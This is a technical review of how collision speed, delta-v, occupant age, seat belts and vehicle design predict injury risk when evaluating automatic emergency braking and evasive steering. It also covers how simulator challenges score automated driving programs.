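B is worse than A on all three measures, but the margin ranges from 50% to a factor of 22. The risk of moderate injury is already fairly high at 15 km/h, so A's ten slow collisions add substantially to its expected moderate injuries. The risk of death at that speed is close to zero, so almost all the expected deaths come from B. If B had only three collisions, it would cause fewer moderate injuries than A (2.6 against 2.8) but still 13 times as many deaths. An evaluator who reports only one injury level can therefore change which system ranks better by choosing a different level.

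The formulas are also unreliable at very low speeds. A logistic curve never reaches zero, and the one for moderate injury still gives a risk of 14% at v = 0. An evaluator who enters an avoided collision as a speed of zero will therefore record 0.14 moderate injuries where none occurred, so the injury risk for avoided collisions must be set to zero by hand. Contacts at walking pace have no such easy correction, and the calculated risk of moderate injury, 18% at 5 km/h, should not be taken literally.

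Other curve shapes are possible. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) uses every fatal crash in France in 2011 and a random one-twentieth of the year's road injuries. Its fit improved when the square of speed replaced speed itself, in a different S-shaped formula:

P = 1 − e^(−e^(α + βv²))

Researchers choose the shape of the curve relating collision speed to injury risk by how well it fits crash data, and most crashes happen at low and moderate speeds. Risk estimates at extreme speeds therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape.

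### Who is hit, and by what

At a given collision speed, the risk of serious injury rises substantially with age. In Monfort and Mueller's formula for the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury or death, each year of age multiplies the odds by about 1.03. For a collision at 50 km/h with a vehicle of average height, the formula gives a risk of 46% for a 30-year-old and 73% for a 70-year-old. Those 40 years raise the risk about as much as an extra 13 km/h of speed. Sex made no meaningful difference.

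The height of the vehicle's front matters mainly in fast collisions. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the bonnet's front edge from photographs and found a median of 75 cm for passenger cars and 109 cm for pickup trucks. At 24 km/h, the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury was 9.4% at the median car height and 11% at the median pickup height. At 56 km/h, the risks were 52% and 91%. A low bonnet strikes an adult's legs and the body rolls onto it, whereas a high one strikes the torso and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

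AEB that slows a vehicle from 56 to 24 km/h before the collision therefore reduces the pedestrian's risk by 43 percentage points if the vehicle is a car and 80 if it is a pickup. An evaluation that uses one curve for all vehicles misses this difference. But the sample included only 18 pickups, and the finding that height steepens the curve was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so the 91% is approximate.

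Vehicle height probably also explains why American curves show a higher risk at a given speed than German ones. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury reached 50% at 49 km/h, compared with about 58 km/h on the averaged German curve. Their separate curve for a vehicle of passenger-car height came close to the German result, which is based mostly on passenger cars.

American estimates also differ from one another. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) used weighted data from crashes in 1994–1998 and estimated a 10% risk of death at 39 km/h. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk reaches 10% only at 50 km/h. They had expected the risk to have grown since the 1990s because vehicles have become taller. To explain the lower risk they found, they suggest that the older sample contained more pickups and large vans. The two estimates are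 closer at higher speeds, with the risk of death reaching 50% at 65 and 68 km/h respectively.

The vehicle's mass has little influence, according to both IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* and *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions* (Lindgren, Kleiven and Li, 2025), a review of research on head injuries. This is because any car is far heavier than a person. If a car of mass M hits a pedestrian of mass m and the two move on together, their common speed is the car's speed multiplied by M ÷ (M + m). At 50 km/h, a 1,200 kg car brings a 75 kg pedestrian to 47.1 km/h and a 1,600 kg SUV brings the same person to 47.8 km/h.

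### Curves built for automated driving

Developers of automated cars need injury estimates for every kind of pedestrian their cars might hit, but the curves described so far exclude children. Waymo and VUFO, a German crash research company, used GIDAS data again to build more complete curves. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, uses records from 1999 to 2021 covering 2,524 people struck by the front of a passenger vehicle, about five times as many as Rosén and Sander had. Its functions predict four levels of injury, from AIS 2+ to AIS 5+, using collision speed, the pedestrian's age, sex and height relative to the bumper, and the vehicle's acceleration before impact. The predicted risk at the same collision speed can therefore differ between a car that was braking hard and one that was not.

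Children were at higher risk than young adults, and the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury. Schubert and colleagues also fitted separate functions for trucks and buses, which were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20% of the pedestrians' worst injuries in collisions with trucks and buses, compared with 6% in collisions with passenger vehicles. The functions for heavy vehicles are much less certain because they are based on only 87 frontal collisions.

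Waymo uses such functions on crashes for which it has video but no medical records. Its *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) describes 335 collisions between human drivers and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in six US cities. Waymo reconstructed the collisions from dashboard camera footage and estimated injury risk with the VUFO models. The cameras also capture crashes that nobody reports to the police, which removes one source of missing cases. But the models are based on German crashes, so the estimates reflect the gaps in GIDAS and its mix of vehicles.

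Video also gives only an approximate collision speed. In an earlier study of 42 pedestrian collisions in Los Angeles, Campolettano and colleagues had video at four frames per second and used the speed at the last frame before contact. A car braking at 9 m/s² loses 8 km/h in the quarter of a second between frames, so their speed for a hard-braking car could be up to 8 km/h too high. The curves apply to frontal impacts, so when the side of a car struck someone, they divided the speed by 1.5, treating a side impact at 15 mph as a frontal one at 10 mph.

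### What speed alone misses

Two pedestrians hit at the same speed can have very different injuries, depending on where the head lands. Laboratories measure this by firing a dummy head at the car and calculating the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from its deceleration:

HIC = largest value of (t2 − t1) × (average deceleration between t1 and t2)^2.5

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is calculated from the head's deceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), and time, in seconds, over an interval usually no longer than 15 milliseconds. A steady deceleration of 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives a HIC of 1,000. Researchers commonly regard a blow above that value as life-threatening.

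Lindgren and colleagues review a set of tests representing a 40 km/h crash, in which the HIC exceeded 5,000 where the head struck a bonnet hinge or one of the stops that support the bonnet. The centre of the windscreen is much softer than its edges. The middle of the bonnet is also fairly soft, provided there is room beneath it. In another experiment, increasing the gap above a hard plate from 20 to 100 mm cut the HIC from 5,000 to 500. The pedestrian's height, posture and leg position in mid-stride all affect where the head lands.

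A risk curve averages over all these differences. This matters little when an evaluator compares two systems whose collisions are spread across the car's front in the same way, but braking can change that spread. If braking delays the collision by 0.3 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h will be about 40 cm further across the car's path, which may move the head's point of impact from the middle of the windscreen to its stiff edge, or from the edge to the middle.

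Hard braking also tips the car forward and lowers its bumper. Chen, Tang and colleagues (*Influence of walking on knee ligament response in car-to-pedestrian collisions*, 2023) simulated emergency braking in a typical saloon car and found a maximum pitch of 1.7 degrees, which lowered the bumper by about 75 mm. When the car was level, its bumper struck the standing pedestrian in the middle of the knee, so the lowered bumper would strike below the knee. The effect on the head seems to be small. Lindgren and colleagues cite simulations and dummy tests in which a pitch of 1 degree slightly changed where the head struck but did not significantly affect its motion when it struck the same place. Pitching therefore matters mainly for leg injuries, which can be disabling but seldom kill, so a curve for deaths is unlikely to reflect its effect.

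The pedestrian then falls to the ground, which Campolettano and colleagues list as the second most common source of head injury, after the windscreen. Lindgren and colleagues leave the ground out of their review, partly because many studies attribute few head injuries to it and partly because a body's movement after the impact is hard to predict. Curves fitted to real crashes account for the fall, since medical records include injuries from the ground, but the curves cannot show whether braking makes the fall more or less harmful.

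### Human body models

To study such effects separately, researchers use human body models, which are computer models of bones, organs, ligaments and skin. The usual method, finite element analysis, divides the body into many small pieces and gives each the stiffness and strength of the tissue it represents. The researcher places the body in front of a model car and sets the speed, posture and bumper height. The software then calculates the forces and deformations in tiny time steps. The output includes quantities that a crash dummy cannot measure, such as how far brain tissue stretches. Simpler models made of rigid segments connected by joints run much faster but cannot show how tissue deforms. Most of the findings that Lindgren and colleagues review come from these simpler models.

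Chen and colleagues used a detailed model called THUMS to study whether walking before a crash, which warms and repeatedly loads the knee ligaments, changes how far they stretch. They simulated three postures, bumpers at normal and lowered height, and collision speeds of 40 and 25 km/h, since AEB can generally slow a 40 km/h impact to about 25 km/h. Walking changed the maximum stretch by up to 10%, and the difference grew to 28% when the researchers allowed for natural variation between ligament samples.

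Chen and colleagues also had to recalibrate the original THUMS knee because it did not move as real knees had in laboratory bending tests. GHBMC, another leading model, assumes significantly different ligament properties. The accuracy of either model's results therefore depends on its tissue data, even if its anatomy is detailed.

These simulations are also slow to run, so researchers normally use them for a limited set of collisions and rely on a risk curve for large AEB comparisons. *Effects of Vehicle Speed, Category, and Front-End Design on Full-Body Injury Risks* describes simulations in which 81 vehicle fronts each struck a simplified GHBMC model at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. Across 35 injury measures from head to leg, speed was the strongest predictor, even though the fronts varied in height, length and angle. All 243 runs used a model of the same mid-sized man, so they cannot show how much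 age or body size would change the result.

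## How change of velocity predicts occupant injury

Collision speed predicts pedestrian injuries well because a person is so light that the car barely slows down. A car's occupants undergo the same change of velocity as the car, which depends on what the car hits. A car that hits a parked bus at 50 km/h stops almost completely, but one that hits a parked car of its own weight at that speed pushes it forward and keeps about half its speed. Evaluators therefore estimate occupant injuries from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity between first contact and the moment the vehicles separate.

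### From closing speed to delta-v

Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. During an impact, the forces between two vehicles are so much larger than the grip of their tyres that their total momentum hardly changes. If one vehicle of mass m1 runs into the back of another of mass m2, the first loses as much momentum as the second gains:

m1 × Δv1 = m2 × Δv2

A second equation describes the rebound. If v is the closing speed, the vehicles separate at a speed of e × v, where e is the coefficient of restitution: 0 if they stay together and 1 for a perfect bounce. The two changes of velocity have to cancel the closing speed and also supply the separation speed:

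Δv1 + Δv2 = (1 + e) × v

Solving the two equations gives

Δv1 = (1 + e) × v × m2 ÷ (m1 + m2)

Δv2 = (1 + e) × v × m1 ÷ (m1 + m2)

Suppose a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide at a closing speed of 60 km/h and do not rebound. The lighter car has a delta-v of 40 km/h and the heavier one 20 km/h, whichever of them was moving. With a slight rebound (e = 0.1), the delta-vs are 44 and 22 km/h. Cars crumple in fast crashes and rebound little, so many evaluators set e to zero. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) does the same. In its example with the largest difference in mass, a 200 kg motorcycle and a 20-tonne lorry collide at a closing speed of 36 km/h. The motorcycle's velocity changes by 35.6 km/h and the lorry's by 0.4 km/h.

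The closing speed has to take direction into account. If two cars meet head-on, each travelling at 30 km/h, their closing speed is 60 km/h. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of safety measures, prints a version of the formula that ignores direction and simply subtracts one vehicle's speed from the other's. That version gives a delta-v of zero for this crash.

Some evaluators ignore the vehicles' masses and set delta-v equal to the impact speed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing failures in automated driving, does this for a car that hits another vehicle from behind and calls it conservative. The resulting estimate is roughly twice the true delta-v if the vehicles weigh the same, but nearly right if the car hits a truck or bus.

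### A rule of thumb for deaths

In 1993 the crash researcher Hans Joksch proposed a simple rule for the risk that a car's driver dies:

risk of death = (delta-v in mph ÷ 71)⁴

In the example above, the driver of the lighter car has a delta-v of 40 km/h (24.9 mph) and a risk of about 1.5%. The driver of the heavier car has half that delta-v and a risk of about 0.09%, which is one-sixteenth as high because the formula raises delta-v to the fourth power. The formula reaches 100% at a delta-v of 71 mph (114 km/h), so a program that uses it has to cap the risk at 100% for higher values.

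Joksch used American crash records from 1980 to 1986, which listed whether each driver survived but lacked delta-v for many of the cars. When Joksch filled the gaps, by two different methods, the risk was lower at every delta-v but still rose with delta-v in the same way. The fourth power is therefore better supported than the 71, which sets the overall level of risk.

*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* bases its learning reward on the rule and describes the rule as a model of severe injury derived from crash tests. But Joksch derived the rule from real crashes, and it predicts death. Many people survive serious injuries, so the rule greatly understates how often such injuries occur.

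### A curve for each injury level

For NHTSA, Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each level of injury. The data came from American crashes between 2010 and 2015 that left at least one car needing a tow. These are three of the curves for frontal crashes, with D standing for delta-v in mph:

MAIS 2+: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.943 − 0.1425D))

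MAIS 3+: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.977 − 0.1620D))

Death: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(9.042 − 0.1571D))

Anyone who died counts at every level.

| Delta-v (km/h) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAIS 2+ | 4.0% | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| MAIS 3+ | 0.7% | 5.0% | 28% | 75% |
| Death, Wang's curve | 0.08% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 23% |
| Death, Joksch's rule | 0.09% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 24% |

An evaluator who mistook Joksch's rule for a serious-injury curve would estimate the risk at 40 km/h as 1.5% instead of 5.0%, and the error would be even larger at 20 km/h.

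The two estimates of the risk of death nearly agree at 20 and 80 km/h, but between those values Joksch's is about two to three times as high as Wang's. Improvements in car safety probably explain some of this gap. The samples also differ, since Joksch counted only drivers and did not separate frontal crashes from others. The choice of estimate affects the calculated benefit of AEB. Under Joksch's rule, halving delta-v always divides the risk by 16. On Wang's curve, halving it divides the risk by 39 from 80 to 40 km/h, but by only 7 from 40 to 20 km/h.

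Joksch's rule has the practical advantage of giving zero risk at a delta-v of zero. Wang's curve for any injury (MAIS 1+) gives 18% there, so an evaluator using it has to enter zero risk by hand for each avoided collision, as with the pedestrian curves.

Wang gives the example of a safety system that cuts delta-v from 40 to 25 mph. On the curves for all crash types, the risk of death falls from 7% to less than 1%, and the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury falls from 40% to 5%. The share of people whose worst injury is exactly MAIS 2 falls only from 29% to 14%, because some people who would have had worse injuries now have moderate ones. If the system cut delta-v from 60 to 40 mph, that share would rise from 3% to 29%, even though everyone would be better off. Cumulative levels such as MAIS 2+ avoid this problem.

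Only 34.5% of the occupants in the database behind the curves had both a usable injury score and a delta-v. Investigators recorded injury scores only for people in cars up to ten years old, and delta-v was often missing for rollovers, sideswipes and collisions with trucks. Minor crashes seldom require a tow, so few of them enter the database, and the curves probably overstate the risk in the minor impacts that tend to occur despite AEB.

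The delta-v values are estimates. Investigators measure how deeply the bodywork was crushed, and software calculates the energy absorbed and, from that, the change of velocity. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* describes the same approach in a British crash database. Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores the change of velocity directly, but Wang left those readings out to avoid mixing two kinds of measurement.

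Above about 56 mph (90 km/h), the all-crash curve for MAIS 1+ drops below the one for MAIS 2+, which would mean that more people have at least a moderate injury than have any injury. Wang attributes such anomalies to small samples, errors in delta-v and extrapolation.

### Front, rear and side impacts

The risk of injury at a given delta-v depends on the direction of the impact. On Wang's curve for rear-end crashes, the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury at 40 km/h is 2.7%, compared with 5.0% for frontal crashes. The rear-end curve does not isolate the risk of being hit from behind, because it covers the people in both cars, and for the striking car the impact is frontal. Two-thirds of the people in the rear-end sample are also in the frontal sample.

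To evaluate AEB in rear-end crashes, an analyst needs the risk in both cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates a delta-v for each, applies a frontal curve to the striking car and a rear-impact curve to the struck one, and combines the results into the probability that at least one injury of the stated severity occurs. If the two risks are independent once the delta-v values are fixed, the combined risk is

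1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

With Wang's curves, if the 1,200 kg car runs into the back of the 2,400 kg car at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the MAIS 3+ risks are 5.0% in the light car and 0.3% in the heavy one, or 5.3% combined. If the heavy car runs into the back of the light one at the same closing speed, the risks are 2.7% in the light car and 0.7% in the heavy one, or 3.4% combined.

An analyst can also work backwards from an acceptable injury risk to a closing speed. Wieberneit and colleagues allow a 1% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury in each car, which they translate into a delta-v of about 23 km/h for the striking car and 31 km/h for the struck one. For the same two cars, this permits a closing speed of 35 km/h if the light car is behind and 46 km/h if the heavy one is, with the light car reaching its delta-v limit first in both cases.

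These limits depend heavily on how much risk the analyst accepts. According to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), most studies of safe speeds use a 10% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury or death. On Wang's frontal curve, a 10% risk corresponds to a delta-v of 47 km/h, about twice the delta-v for a 1% risk.

Side impacts are more dangerous than frontal ones at the same delta-v, since a door offers far less crumple space than a bonnet. Devane, Koya and colleagues report in *Injury Risk Estimation in Far-Side Impacts* that above a delta-v of 48 km/h, near-side crashes, in which the car is hit on the occupant's side, are the leading cause of MAIS 3+ injuries, followed by far-side crashes. An injury risk curve based on frontal crashes would therefore understate the benefit of an AEB system that prevents side impacts at junctions.

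### Seat belts and age

The National Academies' *Evaluation and Comparison of Roadside Crash Injury Metrics* (2023) includes a model of frontal crashes that adds seat belts and age to delta-v. Its data cover 494 front-seat occupants of cars whose event data recorders stored the crash. The risk of a MAIS 2+ injury is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(8.445 − 0.674v + 1.812B − 3.469A))

Here v is delta-v in metres per second, B is 1 for someone wearing a seat belt and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for someone aged 65 or over and 0 otherwise.

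| | Delta-v of 20 km/h | Delta-v of 40 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65, belted | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Under 65, unbelted | 0.9% | 28% |
| 65 or over, belted | 4.5% | 67% |
| 65 or over, unbelted | 23% | 93% |

Wearing a belt reduces the risk of injury by as much as lowering delta-v by about 10 km/h. Being 65 or over raises the risk by as much as an extra 19 km/h. In the model, being in this age group multiplies the odds of injury by 32, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 106. Sex, obesity, seat position and type of vehicle had no significant effect. The sample contained too few serious injuries to fit a model for MAIS 3+ injuries.

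For younger occupants, wearing a belt lowers risk by less than one percentage point at 20 km/h and by 22 points at 40 km/h. *Preliminary injury risk estimation for occupants involved in frontal crashes* found the same pattern in computer simulations at 30 to 80 km/h, where the gap between belted and unbelted occupants widened as delta-v rose.

A curve based on delta-v alone reflects the mix of ages and belt use in its sample. Wang's frontal curve gives a 20% risk of a MAIS 2+ injury at 40 km/h, compared with 5.9% for a younger belted person and 67% for an older one. This matters little if the evaluated system protects a similar population, but it matters more in a country where fewer people wear belts or for a car model that mostly older people buy.

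Dean and Riexinger used models of this type in *Estimating the Contributions of Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Support Systems* to forecast the effect of AEB in the United States. Their side-impact model includes whether the impact was on the occupant's side instead of the occupant's age. For collisions that AEB does not prevent, they lowered every delta-v by 34%, the median reduction in an earlier study, and recalculated the injuries.

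Applying the average cut in delta-v to every crash can overstate the benefit of AEB, because risk rises steeply with delta-v. Suppose all crashes have the same delta-v. Under Joksch's rule, cutting it by 34% in every crash would prevent 81% of deaths. If AEB instead cut it by 68% in half of the crashes and did nothing in the rest, the average cut would still be 34%, but only 49% of deaths would be prevented. Simulating each crash separately avoids this error.

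### Measures that take in more of the crash

Delta-v does not reflect how quickly the velocity changes. A car that loses 40 km/h in 80 milliseconds decelerates at an average of 14 g, while one that takes 120 milliseconds averages 9 g. Wusk and Gabler point out in *Evaluation of Vehicle-Based Crash Severity Metrics Using Event Data Recorders* that delta-v accounts for neither the pattern of deceleration over time, known as the crash pulse, nor the seat belts and airbags that restrain the occupant.

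Engineers who test guardrails and other roadside hardware often use two alternatives. The Acceleration Severity Index (ASI) compares the car's acceleration in each direction with a threshold. *Experimental and Numerical Assessment of Supporting Road Signs Masts Family* gives the formula, with accelerations in g:

ASI = largest value of √((forward ÷ 12)² + (sideways ÷ 9)² + (vertical ÷ 10)²)

A purely frontal deceleration of 12 g or a purely sideways acceleration of 9 g gives an ASI of 1. The second alternative, Occupant Impact Velocity (OIV), is the speed at which an occupant free to move would strike the inside of the car.

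Occupant impact velocity and the acceleration severity index take more computing than delta-v, but neither predicts injury noticeably better. In *Comparison of Roadside Crash Injury Metrics using Event Data Recorders*, Gabauer and Gabler matched recorder data from 180 real crashes with the occupants' injuries and fitted separate risk curves for belted and unbelted people. They found no significant advantage for either measure, although a sample of 180 could miss a small one.

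In the National Academies' models, an extra metre per second of occupant impact velocity (OIV) has nearly the same effect on the odds of injury as an extra metre per second of delta-v. This is unsurprising, because a free-moving occupant keeps travelling at the original speed while the car slows, and so hits the interior at roughly the speed the car has lost by then. In a frontal crash, that is usually most of the car's delta-v.

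The crash pulse also matters less for judging AEB than for comparing models of car. A comparison of the same crash with and without AEB uses the same car, with the same crumple zone and seat belts, whereas two models can differ in both.

Delta-v is least reliable for predicting neck injuries in slow rear-end crashes. *A multimodal approach for assessing the risk of cervical spine injury* cites research in which delta-v correlated only weakly with symptoms, and an American analysis in which many people reported neck complaints after impacts of 15 km/h or less. However, *Is Acceleration a Valid Proxy for Injury Risk* pooled data on 114 occupants from two studies and found that neck injuries were more common, more severe and longer-lasting at higher delta-v. Both findings can be true, because average risk can rise with delta-v while individual outcomes vary widely. Most of these neck injuries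 are classed as minor, so MAIS 2+ and MAIS 3+ curves leave them out. AEB turns some fast rear-end crashes into slow ones that still cause such injuries.

### Estimating injuries from a track test

Cellina and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, needed to estimate injury from track tests that involved no collisions. In the 20 AEB runs described earlier, of which 16 were successful, the fitted odds of failure rose by 3.9% for each extra km/h, which would mean a rise of almost half over 10 km/h. But if speed had no effect, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 45% of the time.

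As a formula, their injury estimate is

P(injury at speed v) = P(AEB fails at speed v) × P(injury in a collision at speed v)

Suppose AEB fails in 20% of approaches at 60 km/h, and the car then hits a stationary car of equal weight without braking. Each car has a delta-v of 30 km/h, and Wang's frontal curve gives a 1.9% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury in the striking car. Multiplying that risk by the 20% failure rate gives about 0.4% per approach.

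Cellina and colleagues used a curve based on collision speed, so they did not need the vehicles' masses. An evaluator has to check which kind of speed a curve uses. Entering a collision speed of 60 km/h as the delta-v in Wang's curve would give a risk of 28%, which is 15 times too high for two cars of equal weight.

If we assume that the collision happens at the initial speed, we get an upper estimate of the injury risk once AEB has failed. The system might still have braked late if the test drivers had not steered away, and on a real road the driver might have braked too. In the example, braking at 9 m/s² over the last 10 metres would reduce the collision speed from 60 to 36 km/h and the MAIS 3+ risk from 1.9% to 0.6%.

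The product of the two probabilities could be too low or too high, because the failure rate is estimated from four failures. This product also applies only to a car already heading for a stationary obstacle, so estimating injuries per year or per kilometre would require data on how often that happens.

Speed may not be the best predictor of failure. In a separate comparison of seven successful runs and five failures, the driver's approach speed, relative to its average, varied about six times as much in the failures as in the successes (p = 0.021). Cellina and colleagues suggest that the software may have treated the changes in speed as a sign that the driver was in control. Some failures occurred within the limits of UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB. Under adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and following distance, the same cars stopped in almost every run. If uneven driving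 causes AEB to fail, a failure curve based only on speed will be misleading for drivers who hold their speed less steadily than professionals on a track.

### Delta-v in driving simulators

Researchers who train driving programs in simulation have begun to report delta-v alongside collision rates. In the 2026 tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the program trained without human data had a delta-v of 14.8 m/s (53 km/h) in its worst collision, compared with 7.4 m/s (26 km/h) for the program that had also learned from human driving. If both were frontal crashes, the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury according to Wang's curve would be 17% in the first and 1.3% in the second.

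Such figures can be interpreted only if speed is clearly defined. Cornelisse and colleagues define their measure as the change in velocity (delta-v) at impact, but call its maximum an "impact velocity". If 14.8 m/s is a closing speed, the delta-v between two equally heavy cars would be 7.4 m/s, and the 17% would fall to 1.3%.

The simulated scenes also contain pedestrians and cyclists, and the car's delta-v is the wrong measure of their injury risk. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h has a delta-v of less than 3 km/h. A simulator that recorded only the car's delta-v would class this collision as trivial, although the pedestrian's risk of death is 14% to 18% according to the pedestrian curves.

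## Lane departure and harm outside the first impact

Collision speed and delta-v describe the impact that AEB tries to prevent, but an emergency manoeuvre can cause a different collision. A car that swerves may hit someone in the next lane, and the driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard.

### Braking against steering

To miss a stationary obstacle by braking, a car needs a stopping distance of v² ÷ 2a. To miss it by steering, the car has to move sideways by about its own width, w. With a constant sideways acceleration b, that takes √(2w ÷ b) seconds, whatever the car's speed. In that time the car travels forward

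steering distance = v × √(2w ÷ b)

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance needed to steer around an obstacle grows only in proportion to speed. The table assumes a car 1.8 metres wide, braking at 9 m/s² or swerving hard at 6 m/s².

| Speed (km/h) | Distance to stop (m) | Distance to steer clear (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 70 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
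| 100 | 42.9 | 21.5 |

Above about 50 km/h, a car can swerve around an obstacle that is too close for it to stop. But as it passes the obstacle, the car is moving sideways at 17 km/h, and it needs another 1.8 metres of width to straighten out. It ends up 3.6 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. If it has to straighten within the first 1.8 metres of sideways movement, the swerve takes 1.4 times as long, and the speed above which swerving needs less distance than braking rises to about 71 km/h.

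Real systems need more room than this. Losada, Páez and colleagues simulated a car that steers around a pedestrian at 40 to 70 km/h when it has too little room to stop, in *Effectiveness of the autonomous braking and evasive steering system OPREVU-AES*. The swerve was stable if it began 12 metres from the pedestrian at speeds up to 55 km/h, 18 metres at up to 65 km/h and 24 metres at up to 70 km/h. Their figures for deceleration and brake build-up imply stopping distances of about 17, 24 and 27 metres at 55, 65 and 70 km/h. Steering therefore needs 3 to 6 metres less than braking at those speeds, but almost the same distance at 56 or 66 km/h, where the distance required for a stable swerve rises to 18 or 24 metres.

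The benefit of adding steering was correspondingly small in real crashes. Losada and colleagues reconstructed 40 pedestrian collisions in Madrid and estimated that a commercial AEB system would have prevented 53.8% of them. Adding steering would have prevented another 2.5%, or one crash, if the pedestrian did not react. This additional benefit rose to 8% if the system responded to pedestrians across a zone 3 metres wide instead of 2, and to 16% if the pedestrian also stopped and stepped back.

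The system cancels the swerve if it detects oncoming traffic or a vehicle approaching from behind. But its rear sensors reach only 5 metres, and a vehicle in the next lane travelling 20 km/h faster covers that distance in 0.9 seconds.

### What counts as a lane departure

A lane departure begins when a tyre crosses the edge of the car's own lane. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) supplies the exact points to measure from. The lane edge is the inner side of the lane marking, or the edge of the road, and testers measure the distance to it from the outermost edge of the tyre. If the lane has width L, the car measures w across its tyres, and its centre is a distance y from the middle of the lane, a car pointing straight ahead leaves its lane when

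y > (L − w) ÷ 2

A 1.8-metre car in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane can move 0.9 metres sideways before it crosses the line. A swerve of one car width therefore puts half the car over the line. A car that has turned crosses slightly earlier, because one of its wheels is further out to the side.

A car can leave its lane without leaving the road. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, describe an entry in the AlpaSim challenge, a simulator contest for driving programs. They placed the outline of a car at 36,843 points along the mapped routes, which follow lane centres. At 5,728 of those points (16%), the outline extended beyond its lane but stayed on the road. It counted as off the road at only 114 points (0.3%).

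Deviation from a path is a separate measure. The challenge allows a car to go up to 4 metres to either side of the original car's recorded path, which is enough for a complete lane change. A program can also measure deviation from its own plan, but this is zero for a planned swerve, wherever the swerve takes the car.

Suppose a car swerves out of the middle of its lane to miss a pedestrian, and the recorded path runs straight on:

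| The car enters | Leaves its lane | Leaves the road | Over 4 m from the recorded path | Possible further harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An empty lane, 3.6 m to the side | Yes | No | No | None, if the lane stays empty |
| The same lane with an oncoming car | Yes | No | No | Head-on collision |
| A pavement with people on it, 2 m to the side | Yes | Yes | No | Pedestrians hit at speed |

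None of these three yes-or-no measures distinguishes entering an empty lane from entering one with an oncoming car. Euro NCAP's lane-keeping tests make this distinction. Its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2024), a draft of the current rules, has separate tests for a car drifting towards the road edge, an oncoming vehicle and an overtaking one. In the oncoming tests, each vehicle travels at up to 100 km/h, so the closing speed can reach 200 km/h.

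Regulators are stricter about automatic swerves. A 2018 proposal added provisions for automated emergency steering to the UN's steering regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*. An automatic swerve must not take the car off the road and, where the lane has markings, it generally must not cross them. Losada and colleagues simulated a car moving into the next lane to pass the pedestrian, which would break that rule on a marked road. A smaller swerve within the lane would be legal, but it helps only if the pedestrian is near the edge of the car's path.

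### From a lane departure to a risk

Crossing a line injures nobody. It exposes people to a further collision, and the expected harm depends on how likely that collision is and how fast it would be:

expected further harm = probability of a further collision × expected injuries in that collision

A car travelling at 70 km/h with a pedestrian 16 metres ahead will hit the pedestrian at 34 km/h if it brakes at 9 m/s². The averaged German curve gives a 15% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury at that speed. If the car swerves without braking, it narrowly misses the pedestrian, and the outcome depends on what is beyond the lane line.

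If the next lane is empty, nobody is hurt and the swerve is better. If an oncoming car of equal weight is in that lane, also travelling at 70 km/h, each car has a delta-v of 70 km/h in a head-on collision. The NHTSA frontal curve gives each driver a 52% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury, or about one serious injury per collision on average. Swerving into that lane does less harm than braking only if the chance of a head-on collision is below about 14%.

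Even light traffic exceeds that limit. If an oncoming car passes a fixed point every 10 seconds on average, a car driving the other way at the same speed meets one every 5 seconds. In two seconds on the wrong side of the road, it has a 33% chance of meeting at least one, assuming cars arrive at random and nobody takes evasive action.

A car that swerves onto a pavement could hit a pedestrian at up to 70 km/h, with a 70% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury. Swerving there is worse than braking if the chance of hitting someone exceeds about 21%.

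A simulation can make the same calculation by continuing each run after the car leaves its lane. The evaluator fills the next lane and the pavement with realistic numbers of vehicles and people, repeats the run many times, and applies an injury curve to any further collision. The result depends on how much traffic the evaluator assumes and whether the other drivers react. When the simulated road has no other traffic, simply recording lane departures is a reasonable substitute, as the Oxford experiment in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* did. An evaluator who simulates further collisions should not also penalize the lane departure, because that counts the same danger twice.

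### AEB in the AlpaSim challenge

The AlpaSim challenge scores a run zero if the car causes a collision with its front or side, leaves the road, or strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path. It scores other runs by how far the car gets, with full marks for 80% of the recorded distance. A run in which a wheel crosses the road edge therefore gets the same score as one in which the car causes a collision at 80 km/h.

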